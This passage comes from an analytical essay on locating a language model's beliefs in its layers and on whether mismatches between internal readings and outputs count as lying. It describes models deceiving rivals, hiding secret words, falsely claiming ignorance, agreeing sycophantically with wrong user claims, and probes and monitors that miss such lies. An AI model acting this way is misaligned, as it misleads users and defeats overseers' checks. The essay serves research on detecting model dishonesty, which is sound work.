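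If being right is what qualifies a layer as the belief, the model believes the truth by construction. Suppose that a model's training text was wrong and the model sincerely takes Sydney to be the capital. A researcher who searched its layers for one that favoured Canberra might find one by luck. On a question with four options, a layer that chooses at random is right a quarter of the time. Among ten such layers, the chance that at least one is right is

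1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the vector it receives, so the true figure would be lower. But the researcher would still tend to conclude that the model knew the answer and failed to give it. That would leave no room for sincere mistakes, which any account of belief has to allow for. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding even holds that a model can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it.

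The training labels can introduce the same bias. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo". We can check a map and label this false, but we don't know how a given model classifies it. If the model classifies it as true, a probe trained to output "false" learns our classification instead of the model's.

Herrmann and Levinstein's version of the accuracy test avoids part of this objection. They would choose the representation using questions on which the model should have true beliefs, then use it to look for false beliefs elsewhere. A researcher who chose layer 20 this way would have to count its answer to an obscure question as the model's belief, even if the answer was wrong. The method therefore allows for false beliefs, but it assumes that the same layer and direction still represent the belief when the subject or context changes. The conversations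 that inverted Gemma's truth readings are a reason to check that assumption each time.

Planting an error would be a more direct test. Researchers could train a model on text that consistently names Sydney as Australia's capital, until the model gave that answer to neutral questions and relied on it in related tasks. The layer that holds the model's belief should then favour "Sydney". A layer that still favoured "Canberra" would be more accurate but a worse candidate for the belief. This fits David Lewis's version of charity, quoted by Herrmann and Levinstein, in which an interpreter should attribute to someone the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy as a working criterion because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading much of the internet, but researchers who had planted an error would know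 at least one of them.

### When a layer represents a claim as neither true nor false

A two-way probe has to put every claim on one side or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that this is a mistake, since a model may have too little support for a claim and also too little for its negation. For a claim φ and the model's learned knowledge K, they choose a threshold ζ above 0.5 and distinguish three cases:

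- φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is false for the model if P(not φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is neither if both probabilities are below ζ.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a model gives "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.4. A two-way probe that divides at 0.5 would label the claim true. Under the three-way definition, the model has no belief about the claim, so a reply of "Canberra" wouldn't contradict one.

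Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show that a common kind of two-way probe gives a high score to "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku", although neither place exists. They built a probe with a separate class for such statements and found a third signal, distinct from the signals for truth and falsehood. They also found that those two signals aren't always mirror images. So when a user's remark weakens the truth signal for "Canberra is the capital", the model may have become undecided rather than come to represent the claim as false.

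Invented place names make it easy to write "neither" statements, but a probe trained on them may learn to detect unfamiliar words. A model could be undecided about whether Canberra or Sydney is Australia's capital, and such a probe might miss this because both names are familiar. Researchers could test the probe on claims about real places that the model judges inconsistently.

Even a sound three-way probe would not show whether the model is undecided at a given layer or has not finished computing its answer. In the invented trace, for example, Canberra and Sydney are tied at layer 26, which could mean either.

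### Values on the way to an answer

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. They used the Jacobian lens to follow three numbers through the layers. 21 (4 + 17) reached the top rank first, at around 71% of the model's depth. 42 (21 × 2) came next, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which each value mattered to the calculation.

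42 is a partial result that the model needs to reach 49, but someone who read only the layer where 42 ranked first could conclude that the model believed the answer was 42 and then said something else. "Canberra" at layer 20 might have a similar role. The model may first look up the capital and then work out what reply the conversation calls for, much as Gemma-2 seems to have done the ordinary addition before adding one.

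This argument shows that we shouldn't treat every middle-layer value as the model's real answer, but it doesn't show that a middle-layer value can't be a belief. Someone who does the sum on paper believes, at the second step, that (4 + 17) × 2 is 42, though this belief is about a different question from the one in the prompt. "Canberra", however, answers the user's question. If layer 20 represents the claim that Australia's capital is Canberra, that is a belief about what the user asked, whatever later layers do with it.

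We can't tell from a lens reading of "Canberra" at layer 20 whether that layer represents the claim that the capital is Canberra. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens treats a vector as a loose collection of concepts. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the lens doesn't show how the model connects them. Similarly, "Canberra" could be part of "the capital is Canberra", of "the user thinks it isn't Canberra", or of no claim at all. A belief is an attitude to a whole claim, so finding the word isn't enough to show that the model believes the capital is Canberra.

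### What the output depends on

Interventions can narrow down which representation is the belief by showing what the model does with each one. Some philosophers would go further and identify the belief with the inner cause of behaviour. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) calls such accounts "deep" because they equate having a belief with having some feature that produces the observable pattern of behaviour. On such an account, a language model's belief would be whichever representation changes the output when researchers alter it.

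Gurnee and colleagues ran many experiments of this kind. In one, they prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The middle layers represented "spider", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. It also took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answers directly, so the "spider" direction wasn't just encoding the answer "8".

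Showing that an output depends on a representation meets the use criterion better than any probe score could, but outputs also depend on things that aren't beliefs, such as grammar and the format of the question. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the output depends on something like a reference to whichever option the user named, which isn't a belief about hydrogen or helium.

A dependence test can also count too few representations as beliefs if it considers only one output. Suppose a model's "Sydney" reply depends on the user's remark and not at all on the representation of Canberra. A researcher who looks only at that reply has to conclude that the Canberra representation is not a belief. By this test, the model could never hold a belief without using it in its reasoning. This is the reverse of the problem with choosing the most accurate layer, which implies that the model could never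 sincerely be wrong.

A further experiment shows that the result depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were similar across eight passages. If a belief is the representation that the output depends on, the swapped representation counts as the model's belief about the language in only the first two of these four tasks.

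### What the model could report

The swap affected the tasks that involved naming the language or reasoning from its name, which suggests another candidate for the belief, namely whatever the model could put into words. Philosophers have a similar view about people, which Marley-Payne calls "intellectualism" in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. On this view, when people's speech and conscious judgement conflict with their other behaviour, their speech and judgement show what they believe. Marley-Payne argues against the view but explains its appeal. Beliefs seem to be intelligent states, and one might think that only states involved in language and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to be beliefs.

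Gurnee and colleagues claim that a small part of each vector, which they call the J-space, is available for report and flexible reasoning. They don't claim to have found beliefs. The J-space part is a combination of a few Jacobian-lens directions, usually no more than 25. To test whether it has a special role, they prompted the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the items' vectors into a J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping one item's J-space part for another's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

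This candidate points to a band of layers rather than a single layer. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also place the reportable content in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary isn't an independent replication, because they wrote it while the Anthropic researchers were still revising the study, partly in response to questions from Dehaene and Naccache.

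A representation can be reportable without being a belief, though. In the copying experiment, "orange" was in the J-space because the researchers had told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits, and imagining an orange doesn't make a person believe that there is one. The J-space also contains words without truth values, so researchers can't yet measure its accuracy or check whether it represents a claim and its negation coherently.

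It is also unclear whether simple facts go through the J-space at all. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the model recalls simple facts without it. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-space directions, scores hardly changed on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Wang and colleagues used to study deference. But scores fell well below a smaller model's on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. If a model can choose "Canberra" from four options without representing it in a reportable form, either some beliefs aren't reportable or answering a multiple-choice question doesn't require a belief.

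### The answer given without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* takes a model's answers to neutral questions as its belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also judges belief from behaviour alone. It draws on a proposal by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel that a language model believes a claim if it reliably states that claim, or something that agrees with it, when asked about it directly.

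A model's answer to a neutral prompt is easy to test for accuracy, and Ward and colleagues show that it can also be tested for coherence. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that says yes to the first two and no to the third fails the coherence test. The answer can't be tested for uniformity or use, because those criteria apply to internal representations. The neutral answer also has to stand in for the model's belief in a different run, where the prompt contains a user's remark.

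According to Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief*, many philosophers hold that a mental state must respond to evidence in some way to count as a belief. A user's "I believe it is Sydney" is weak evidence, so a model's belief about Australia's capital could differ between a prompt that includes this remark and one that doesn't. The condition also counts against the assumption that a stable middle layer is the best place to look for beliefs. If a layer favoured "Canberra" whatever the prompt contained, it would be a dependable store of facts, but its representation would look less like a belief by this standard.

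A representation doesn't count as a belief just because it changes with the prompt. Schouten and colleagues tested a probe whose output changed about as much in response to random characters as to real premises. A belief about a capital city should change more in response to an atlas than to a guess, and more in response to a guess than to random characters. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change within a conversation, but note that it may be reasonable to require some stability.

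### Belief as a property of the whole system

Schwitzgebel would object to searching for a layer at all. His *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* argues that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways people associate with that belief. He calls this collection of dispositions a stereotype. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants milk, and feel surprised to find none. For language models, he has proposed a separate notion, "belief*", which leaves out conscious experience.

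The blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) uses a thought experiment to defend the view that belief depends on behaviour and experience rather than internal architecture. It describes aliens whose behaviour and experiences match ours but whose minds have a very different architecture. If belief depended on the architecture, we might have to deny that the aliens believed anything they seemed to believe. The post argues that it is better to say they do have these beliefs.

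Interpretationism also bases belief on outward facts. Davidson and Daniel Dennett held that someone has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of her behaviour in its environment attributes to her. *Superficialism about Belief* points out that, on this view, a lump of balsa wood that always behaved exactly like a person who thought plaid dungarees were hideous would also think they were hideous.

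An advantage of the dispositional account is that it allows for a model that answers "Canberra" to one prompt and "Sydney" to another. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses people whose sincere judgements don't match the rest of their conduct. His example is Juliet, a philosophy professor who says that all races are equally intelligent but whose automatic reactions suggest otherwise. He argues that she is "in between" believing and not believing it. A model that gives in to some users and not to others might be in between too. If so, it would be a mistake to ask which of its layers has the real answer.

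Other philosophers treat such cases as fragmented belief, in which a person can have several sets of beliefs, each consistent in itself, with different sets guiding her in different situations. A man might know which colleague handles payroll when he has a question about his salary, but fail to think of her when someone asks who works on the third floor. A model could likewise have one belief that plain questions call up and another that a user's remark calls up. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly allow that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

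Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, distinguishes belief from what she calls alief, an automatic, associative response to one's surroundings that leads directly to behaviour without involving desires. For example, someone on a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon may believe that it is safe and still tremble. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, asks more generally whether we should attribute beliefs based on what people sincerely endorse or on what they do and feel.

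It isn't obvious which layer would hold the alief. "Canberra" at layer 20 could be a mere association with "capital of Australia" that the model corrects after processing the whole prompt, or "Sydney" could be an automatic reaction to the user's remark. Gendler's aliefs have an emotional component, for which these experiments provide no evidence. Her distinction still suggests a test, because an automatic switch to "Sydney" should depend little on how reliable the user is. Joswin and colleagues found that a physician's hint did more damage than a student's. This counts against a purely automatic reaction, although a model could have learned a stronger automatic response to the word "physician".

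All these behavioural accounts face the difficulty that language models don't do very much. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model has no use for the winnings. However, researchers have complete access to a model's internal vectors, which they have never had with people. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model, though they accept that many accounts of belief don't require an inner representation. Ward and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their behavioural test, describing its questions as a narrow window on a model's beliefs.

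The dispositional account also implies that two models that behave alike in every situation have the same beliefs, even if one overrides "Canberra" in its late layers and the other never retrieves it. Schwitzgebel would accept this, but it makes his account less useful for interpreting a middle-layer reading.

### A belief that doesn't drive the disputed answer

The behavioural and internal approaches can be combined. Even if interventions show that the middle-layer representation "Canberra" has no effect on the reply "Sydney", that representation could still be a belief. A guest who believes a bridge is unsafe may agree with his host that it is safe, then avoid it on the drive home. Similarly, a middle-layer representation might fail the use criterion for the disputed answer but pass it for other outputs.

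Gurnee and colleagues found one case where an internal objection seems to have had little effect on what the model said next. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which reasonable people disagree, then wrote the opening of its reply themselves, using the option it had rejected. The Jacobian lens showed "BUT" strongly at that point, but the model went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases. When they opened the reply with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or with a choice that plainly didn't suit the person described, the model nearly always corrected itself or ended the reply. The "BUT" concerned a preference, and nobody has shown that it guided any other behaviour.

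To show that a suppressed belief about Canberra does guide other behaviour, researchers could build on another of their experiments. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the representation of France for that of another country, such as China, and asked about its capital, its language and its continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the same kind of swap gave the expected new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. The failures were concentrated where the original concept had been weak to begin with. Nobody was pressing the model to accept a falsehood in these trials, but researchers could add that:

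1. A user says "I believe it is Sydney", and the model replies "Sydney".
2. The user then asks for help with a form that requires the state or territory of Australia's capital.
3. The researchers repeat the conversation and keep the reply "Sydney", but at the position where the model produced it they swap the middle-layer representation of Canberra for that of Melbourne.

The two versions of the form could turn out in several ways:

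| Without the swap | With the swap | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Capital Territory | Victoria | The middle-layer representation guides the form although the reply was "Sydney" |
| Australian Capital Territory | Australian Capital Territory | The model looks up the capital again for the form |
| New South Wales | New South Wales | The model continues as if Sydney were the capital |

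"Victoria" could also appear just because the researchers had inserted Melbourne. As a control, they would have to insert Melbourne in place of a city unrelated to the question, such as Perth, and find that the form didn't change. They would also need to use several tasks besides the form, because a belief should guide all of them consistently.

In the second outcome, the model would still be disposed to treat Canberra as the capital, and Schwitzgebel would count that towards believing it. But that disposition would come from what the model learned in training, not from the "Canberra" that a lens found at layer 20 of the first reply.

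## Lying, error and influence under a mismatch definition of dishonesty

Suppose researchers ran the form experiment and found that a model which had just replied "Sydney" went on treating Canberra as Australia's capital because of something in its middle layers. That would be good evidence that the model believed one answer and stated another. It wouldn't show that the model lied, because many definitions of lying require more than a mismatch between belief and statement.

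### What a lie requires

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a traditional one, in which a speaker lies by making a statement to another person that the speaker believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true.

A lie in this sense can be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the guards find him there.

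The main dispute is whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated in an exam and tells the dean that he didn't. The dean punishes only students who confess, so the student doesn't need to convince him and doesn't intend to. Carson calls this a lie because the student vouches for something he doesn't believe. Don Fallis and Roy Sorensen also drop the intention to deceive, and define lying as a kind of insincere assertion. Jennifer Lackey keeps a weaker requirement, that the speaker intends to be deceptive, and she thinks the student meets it because he means to conceal information. *Lying and Deception* suggests that the standard definition may still capture the kind of lie philosophers mainly care about, even if other kinds exist.

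A definition of lying that doesn't require an intention to deceive needs another way to separate lies from jokes, novels and lines in a play. Carson says that liars explicitly or implicitly guarantee the truth of what they say. Jennifer Saul requires speakers to believe they are in a setting where they give such a guarantee, and she thinks it is unclear whether people who repeat a totalitarian state's slogans to one another are in such a setting. Language models write fiction, play characters and continue patterns on request, so the same doubt applies to many of their outputs.

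Carson also relaxes the belief condition, requiring only that the speaker doesn't believe the statement or thinks it probably false. A model undecided between Canberra and Sydney could therefore lie under his definition by naming either city as if the answer were settled, though it couldn't under the traditional definition.

### The mismatch definition

The proposal to define dishonesty as a mismatch between internal state and output keeps the statement and the contrary belief, and leaves out the addressee and the intention. For a question and a prompt *x*, let a(x) be the answer that the model's output asserts, h_l(x) the vector at layer *l*, and D_l a decoder such as a lens or a probe. The decoder returns the answer that the layer represents as true, or "none" if no answer qualifies. Then:

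the model is dishonest at layer *l* if D_l(h_l(x)) ≠ none and D_l(h_l(x)) ≠ a(x)

The invented trace below comes from a six-layer model that outputs "Sydney". An answer qualifies if its decoded probability is above 0.5.

| Layer | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Represented as true | Verdict at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | none | no verdict |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Sydney | honest |
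| 3 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Canberra | dishonest |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Canberra | dishonest |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.07 | none | no verdict |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | Sydney | honest |

The same reply counts as honest at two layers and dishonest at two others. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove the verdicts at layers 2 and 3, and lowering it to 0.46 would make the reply count as honest at layer 5.

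Calling a model dishonest whenever *any* layer disagrees with its output would avoid the choice between layers, but it would make most of what a model writes count as dishonest, since early guesses change so often in ordinary text. Suppose the later layers had instead favoured Canberra and the model had given that answer. Layer 2 would still favour Sydney, perhaps because Sydney is the better-known city, so the model would count as dishonest for giving the right answer after a poor first guess.

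The verdict can also change with the probe's training data, even at the same layer. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied models in a game where the prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, and the model should give the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. After training with rewards, Gemma-2-9B answered every rival in the test falsely. At its last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies read the true value in the rival conversations with an AUROC of 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

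Like Mallen and colleagues' probes for Alice's answers, the first probe could have learned either the truth or the answer that the model should give, since the two always match with allies. With rivals they are opposites, which means that

AUROC for the true value + AUROC for the answer the model should give = 1

and a score of 0.006 for one is a score of 0.994 for the other. Anyone who used the first probe as the decoder would find that the last layer represents what the model outputs, and would call the model honest. With the second probe, the same vectors would make it dishonest.

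Jayabahu cautions that the second probe could be detecting a copy of the prompt, rather than anything the model believes, because the prompt states the secret value. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. But the result still shows that a mismatch definition is incomplete until it specifies a decoder as well as a layer.

### When a probe is right and the model is wrong

If a probe answers more questions correctly than the model does, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows more than it says. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this interpretation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible answers with the output of a linear probe on its last layer, and sorted the disagreements into three main kinds:

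- In *confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain.
- In "*deception*", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- In *heterogeneity*, the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.

A difference in average accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. In a talk also titled *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and a probe that is right 75% of the time. Out of 100 questions, there could be five that only the probe gets right, which would be candidates for deception. But there could instead be 20 that only the probe gets right and 15 that only the model gets right.

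The results for GPT-J look more like that second possibility. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column is for a weighted average of the model's probabilities and the probe's:

| Questions | Model | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes/no questions) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

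On SciQ, combining the probe with the model's answers beat the probe alone by 1.9 points. If the probe had measured the model's beliefs and the model had sometimes lied about them, adding the answers should have made the result worse. The improvement means the answers contained correct information the probe had missed.

Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many mistakes. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were at chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the results. Many of the apparent deceptions may therefore come from an ineffective prompt.

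The probe also has an unfair advantage, because researchers train it, but not the model, on labelled examples of the task. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on questions and answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. They attributed much of the original difference to calibration, because the probe's confidence matched its accuracy better than the model's did.

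They describe "deception", as they define it, as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. But it isn't strictly necessary, because their category requires the probe to be right and the model's answer to be wrong. That would exclude a model that, like Sartre's prisoner, held a false belief and gave a true but insincere answer. A linear probe could also miss a belief that the model stores in another form. The experiments used two small models from before 2022, so the proportions may not hold for current ones. The sorting is still useful because anyone who uses it to allege a lie must show that the probe and the model's output are both confident.

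### Hiding a word without saying anything false

Keeping a secret can also cause a mismatch between a middle layer and the next word. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game based on Taboo. Each version has a secret word, such as "smile", and gives the user hints without saying it. The training conversations never included the word, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

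At layer 32 of 42, the logit lens often gave "smile" a high probability while the model was writing about something else. To recover the secret automatically, Cywiński and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a whole reply and removed every word the model had used. The secret was among the top five remaining words in at least one of ten replies for 75% of the models, and it ranked first at least once for 35%. Asking for the word directly never worked, but a second language model that read the hints guessed it at least once in ten tries for 95% of the models.

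A hint can be true while layer 32 represents the word the model is hiding. The traditional definition doesn't count this as lying, because it excludes omissions. Applied strictly, the mismatch definition doesn't classify the hint as honest or dishonest, because a hint doesn't answer the question "What is the secret word?" A monitor that only compared the lens's top word with the next token would flag every hint.

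The game is harder to classify when a user guesses the word, which the models must not confirm. Suppose the word is "smile" and the user asks, "Is it 'smile'?" If the model offers another hint, it is still only concealing the word. If it answers "No", it makes a false statement, but it may not be lying. The user never guessed correctly in the training conversations, so the model learned only to reject guesses and may reject them whether or not they are right. Researchers could test whether it responds differently to right and wrong guesses, for example by giving less revealing hints after a right one. Cywiński and colleagues call the model's behavior in the game a form of dishonesty, which is reasonable if dishonesty includes keeping secrets, but a lens reading can't show whether the model is lying or only keeping a secret.

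### Belief and intention without a layer

*The MASK Benchmark* avoids the choice of layer by defining a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent of causing someone to believe it. The researchers find the belief by asking a neutral question three times, and for yes/no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief and don't count its statement as a lie. They record evasive replies separately. In early 2025, the share of lies among the ten models they list ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

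They build intent into the scenarios rather than testing for it, for example by having the model write press statements that could mislead the public. To check their labels, they took GPT-4o out of the scenario and asked it about its earlier statement. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the model can answer by comparing the old statement with what it would say now, and the labels already rest on that comparison. Neither measurement shows what the model represented while writing the statement.

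*The MASK Benchmark* also excludes prompts that might change the model's belief, such as claims of new evidence. A user who says "I believe it is Sydney" may change the model's belief too, so the benchmark's formula doesn't directly apply to sycophantic agreement.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) provides a test for the missing intention. It defines an agent's intention by the agent's reasons for choosing an action. Ward and colleagues, whose question-answering test treats belief as a matter of behaviour, adapted this definition for language models. A model with prompt *c* intends an outcome *o* if its response changes meaningfully when *c* is changed to guarantee that *o* will happen anyway. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model tells them to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is on its way and the model now suggests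 aspirin, it intended its first reply to get an ambulance called.

The result for "Sydney" depends on which outcome the model is suspected of intending. If the suspected outcome is that the user believes Sydney is the capital, the user's own remark already guarantees it. The model answers "Sydney" anyway, so by this test it didn't intend to *cause* the belief. It could still intend the user to keep the belief, as a flatterer might. Testing that would require a prompt in which no answer from the model could change the user's mind.

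To test whether a model answers as it does to please the user, one could tell it that the user has already given the conversation the highest rating. A switch to "Canberra" would then suggest that the model gave its first answer to please the user. When Shapira and colleagues told current commercial models that the user wouldn't see the reply, the models deferred about as much as before. Their test differs slightly because it makes pleasing the user impossible instead of guaranteed. But in both tests the reply can't affect whether the user is pleased, so the result is evidence against an intention to please.

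Models also vary their answers for irrelevant reasons, so Ward and colleagues look for consistent changes over many prompts. Neither their test nor the benchmark can distinguish a late override from redirected retrieval, since in both cases the model answers "Canberra" to the neutral question and "Sydney" to the user. The distinction may not matter for deciding whether to trust a model, but it does matter for catching the falsehood inside the model before it reaches the user.

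### A correct label that late layers replace

GPT-J's accuracy fell by about ten points after layer 16 when it was given false examples. For the film reviews among the affected questions, the mismatch definition applied at layer 16 counts the model as dishonest, since the layer favours "Positive" and the model outputs "Negative". This verdict has some merit, because the words kept their ordinary meaning and anyone who saw only the label would form a false belief about the review.

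But the output is hardly an assertion if the model is following the relabelling in its prompt. An employee whose manager files every complaint under "Praise" doesn't lie to the manager by doing the same. On Carson's account, the employee doesn't guarantee that the customer was pleased, and GPT-J's output likewise doesn't guarantee that its label is true. The output isn't clearly an error either, because a swapped label is the correct response to such a task.

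The remaining possibility is that the examples influenced the model, perhaps in a way a user would want. One could test this by keeping the examples in the prompt and asking in ordinary words whether the last reviewer liked the film. If the model answered "yes" after labelling the review "Negative", it would be using the label as a code. If it answered "no", the examples would have changed its judgement of the review, and error would be a more plausible explanation. GPT-J was not trained as an assistant and may not answer such a question reliably, so the test would work better on a newer model.

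The swapped labels would count as a lie only under a stronger condition, that the model uses them when its prompt indicates that a reader would take them literally and stops when nobody could be misled.

### A wrong answer that the user's opinion retrieves

When a user states a wrong opinion, the lens shows no middle layer where the correct answer ranks first. If the lens is used to read the model's belief, the reply therefore counts as honest under the mismatch definition at every layer where the lens yields an answer. The benchmark instead treats the model's neutral answer as its belief, so the same reply contradicts that belief and could count as a lie.

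The neutral answer seems to me the worse guide here, or at least it assumes more, because the model never retrieved it in the run that produced "Sydney". A witness who repeats what a lawyer has just suggested, without consulting her own memory, isn't lying in the traditional sense, even if she would have remembered correctly on her own. She might still be lying under Carson's weaker condition, which she meets if she vouches for the lawyer's version without believing it. A model might likewise output the option that the user named without representing it as true. Chen and colleagues' opinion heads leave this possibility open, since what they transmit is mostly a reference to that option.

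Influence is the best description on present evidence. Whether it is also an error depends on how the model weighs the opinion. A model that follows good sources and discounts poor ones is revising its answer, perhaps too readily, whereas one that follows any option a user mentions has a fault in how it retrieves answers. Joswin and colleagues found that a physician's hint outweighs a student's, which suggests revision, but a proper test would vary the reliability of the source and keep everything else in the prompt the same. The form experiment would also help by showing whether the model goes on to treat Sydney as the capital.

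### Agreement while an error signal is present

The case for a lie is strongest when the model agrees with the user's claim but internally represents it as false. With a suitable truth probe, the model would then count as dishonest in the layers where the probe can read that representation, even if "Canberra" never appeared in the lens. The belief condition requires only that the model represent the claim as false.

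It is hard to show that the signal marks falsehood. In the experiments on agreement, it could also mark lower confidence, or a conflict between the user's answer and the model's. False claims of ignorance allow a cleaner test, because an honest speaker can use exactly the same words. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied replies to hazardous questions in which a model says "I do not know the answer." Sometimes the model has given the answer when nobody was pressing it to lie, and sometimes it really doesn't know. The replies from Llama-3.3-70B included 78 false denials and 112 honest ones with this exact wording.

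They tried two kinds of direction. They derived the first by having the model play deceptive and honest characters, and it mostly detected the wording of a denial. With the wording held fixed, its three main versions did no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions could. They derived the second, a knowledge direction, by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated false denials from honest ones in two of the four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth.

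So in some models, a signal that the answer is known is present during the denial. The wording of the reply can't explain this signal, but the questions could, because they differ between the two groups. Lying also involves more than knowing the answer. The same comparison would be worth making for sycophantic agreement, with replies that all read "Yes, that's right" to users who are sometimes wrong.

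If the signal passed that test, it would be harder to call the reply an error, though still possible, since people sometimes notice a doubt and give it too little weight. Before calling the reply a lie, I would want to see the signal guide something else the model does, such as avoiding the false claim in a later calculation. If the signal faded whenever the user seemed reliable, it would look like one consideration among several, and "influence" would be the better word. I think this is the most likely of the four cases to turn out to be a lie, but nobody has shown that it is.

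### A conversation that turns the truth readings around

After the conversation about chakras, Gemma's answers were false, but the probe classified them as true. Under the mismatch definition, they were not dishonest at any layer from the first one where truth is readable onward. The definition would give the same result for a sincere convert and an actor who never leaves the role.

An actor who says a false line isn't normally lying, because nobody is supposed to believe it. But a user who asks a chatbot about chakras may believe the answer. Al Zami and colleagues cite an argument by Marks and colleagues that a model could deceive by switching to an ignorant character, even though "no persona is ever lying". On that view, the dishonest step, if there is one, is adopting a role that doesn't know the truth.

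That would be a lie only if the model adopted the role *because* the role misleads. Nothing in the chakras experiment suggests this, since the researchers supplied a conversation that another model had written. Ward and colleagues call a trait reflective when it mirrors the model's behaviour earlier in the interaction, and they found that truthfulness can be reflective in some contexts and constant in others. A model that has defended chakras for several turns may simply keep doing so to stay consistent.

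I think "influence" is again the safest label, though the answers are also clearly errors if the model has come to accept them. Two tests would help distinguish a changed belief from a role. The first is to train a new probe within the conversation, since Jayabahu's results show that a probe's reading can reverse while the truth remains perfectly readable. The second is to ask the model to step out of the role, as the researchers did with GPT-4o, and see whether it repeats its answers. Even if it retracted them at once, the request itself might have changed its belief.

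### Can the definition be repaired?

The simplest fix is to choose the layer in advance. This stops a researcher from searching for a layer that makes the model look dishonest, but the chosen layer may still be the wrong one. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by language models, read its probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B. On false denials of knowledge, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.12, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues report that a probe with the same kind of training ranked them well at the middle layer, but still flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold. A researcher would therefore also have to choose the decoder and threshold in advance, then validate all three choices on statements whose honesty is already known.

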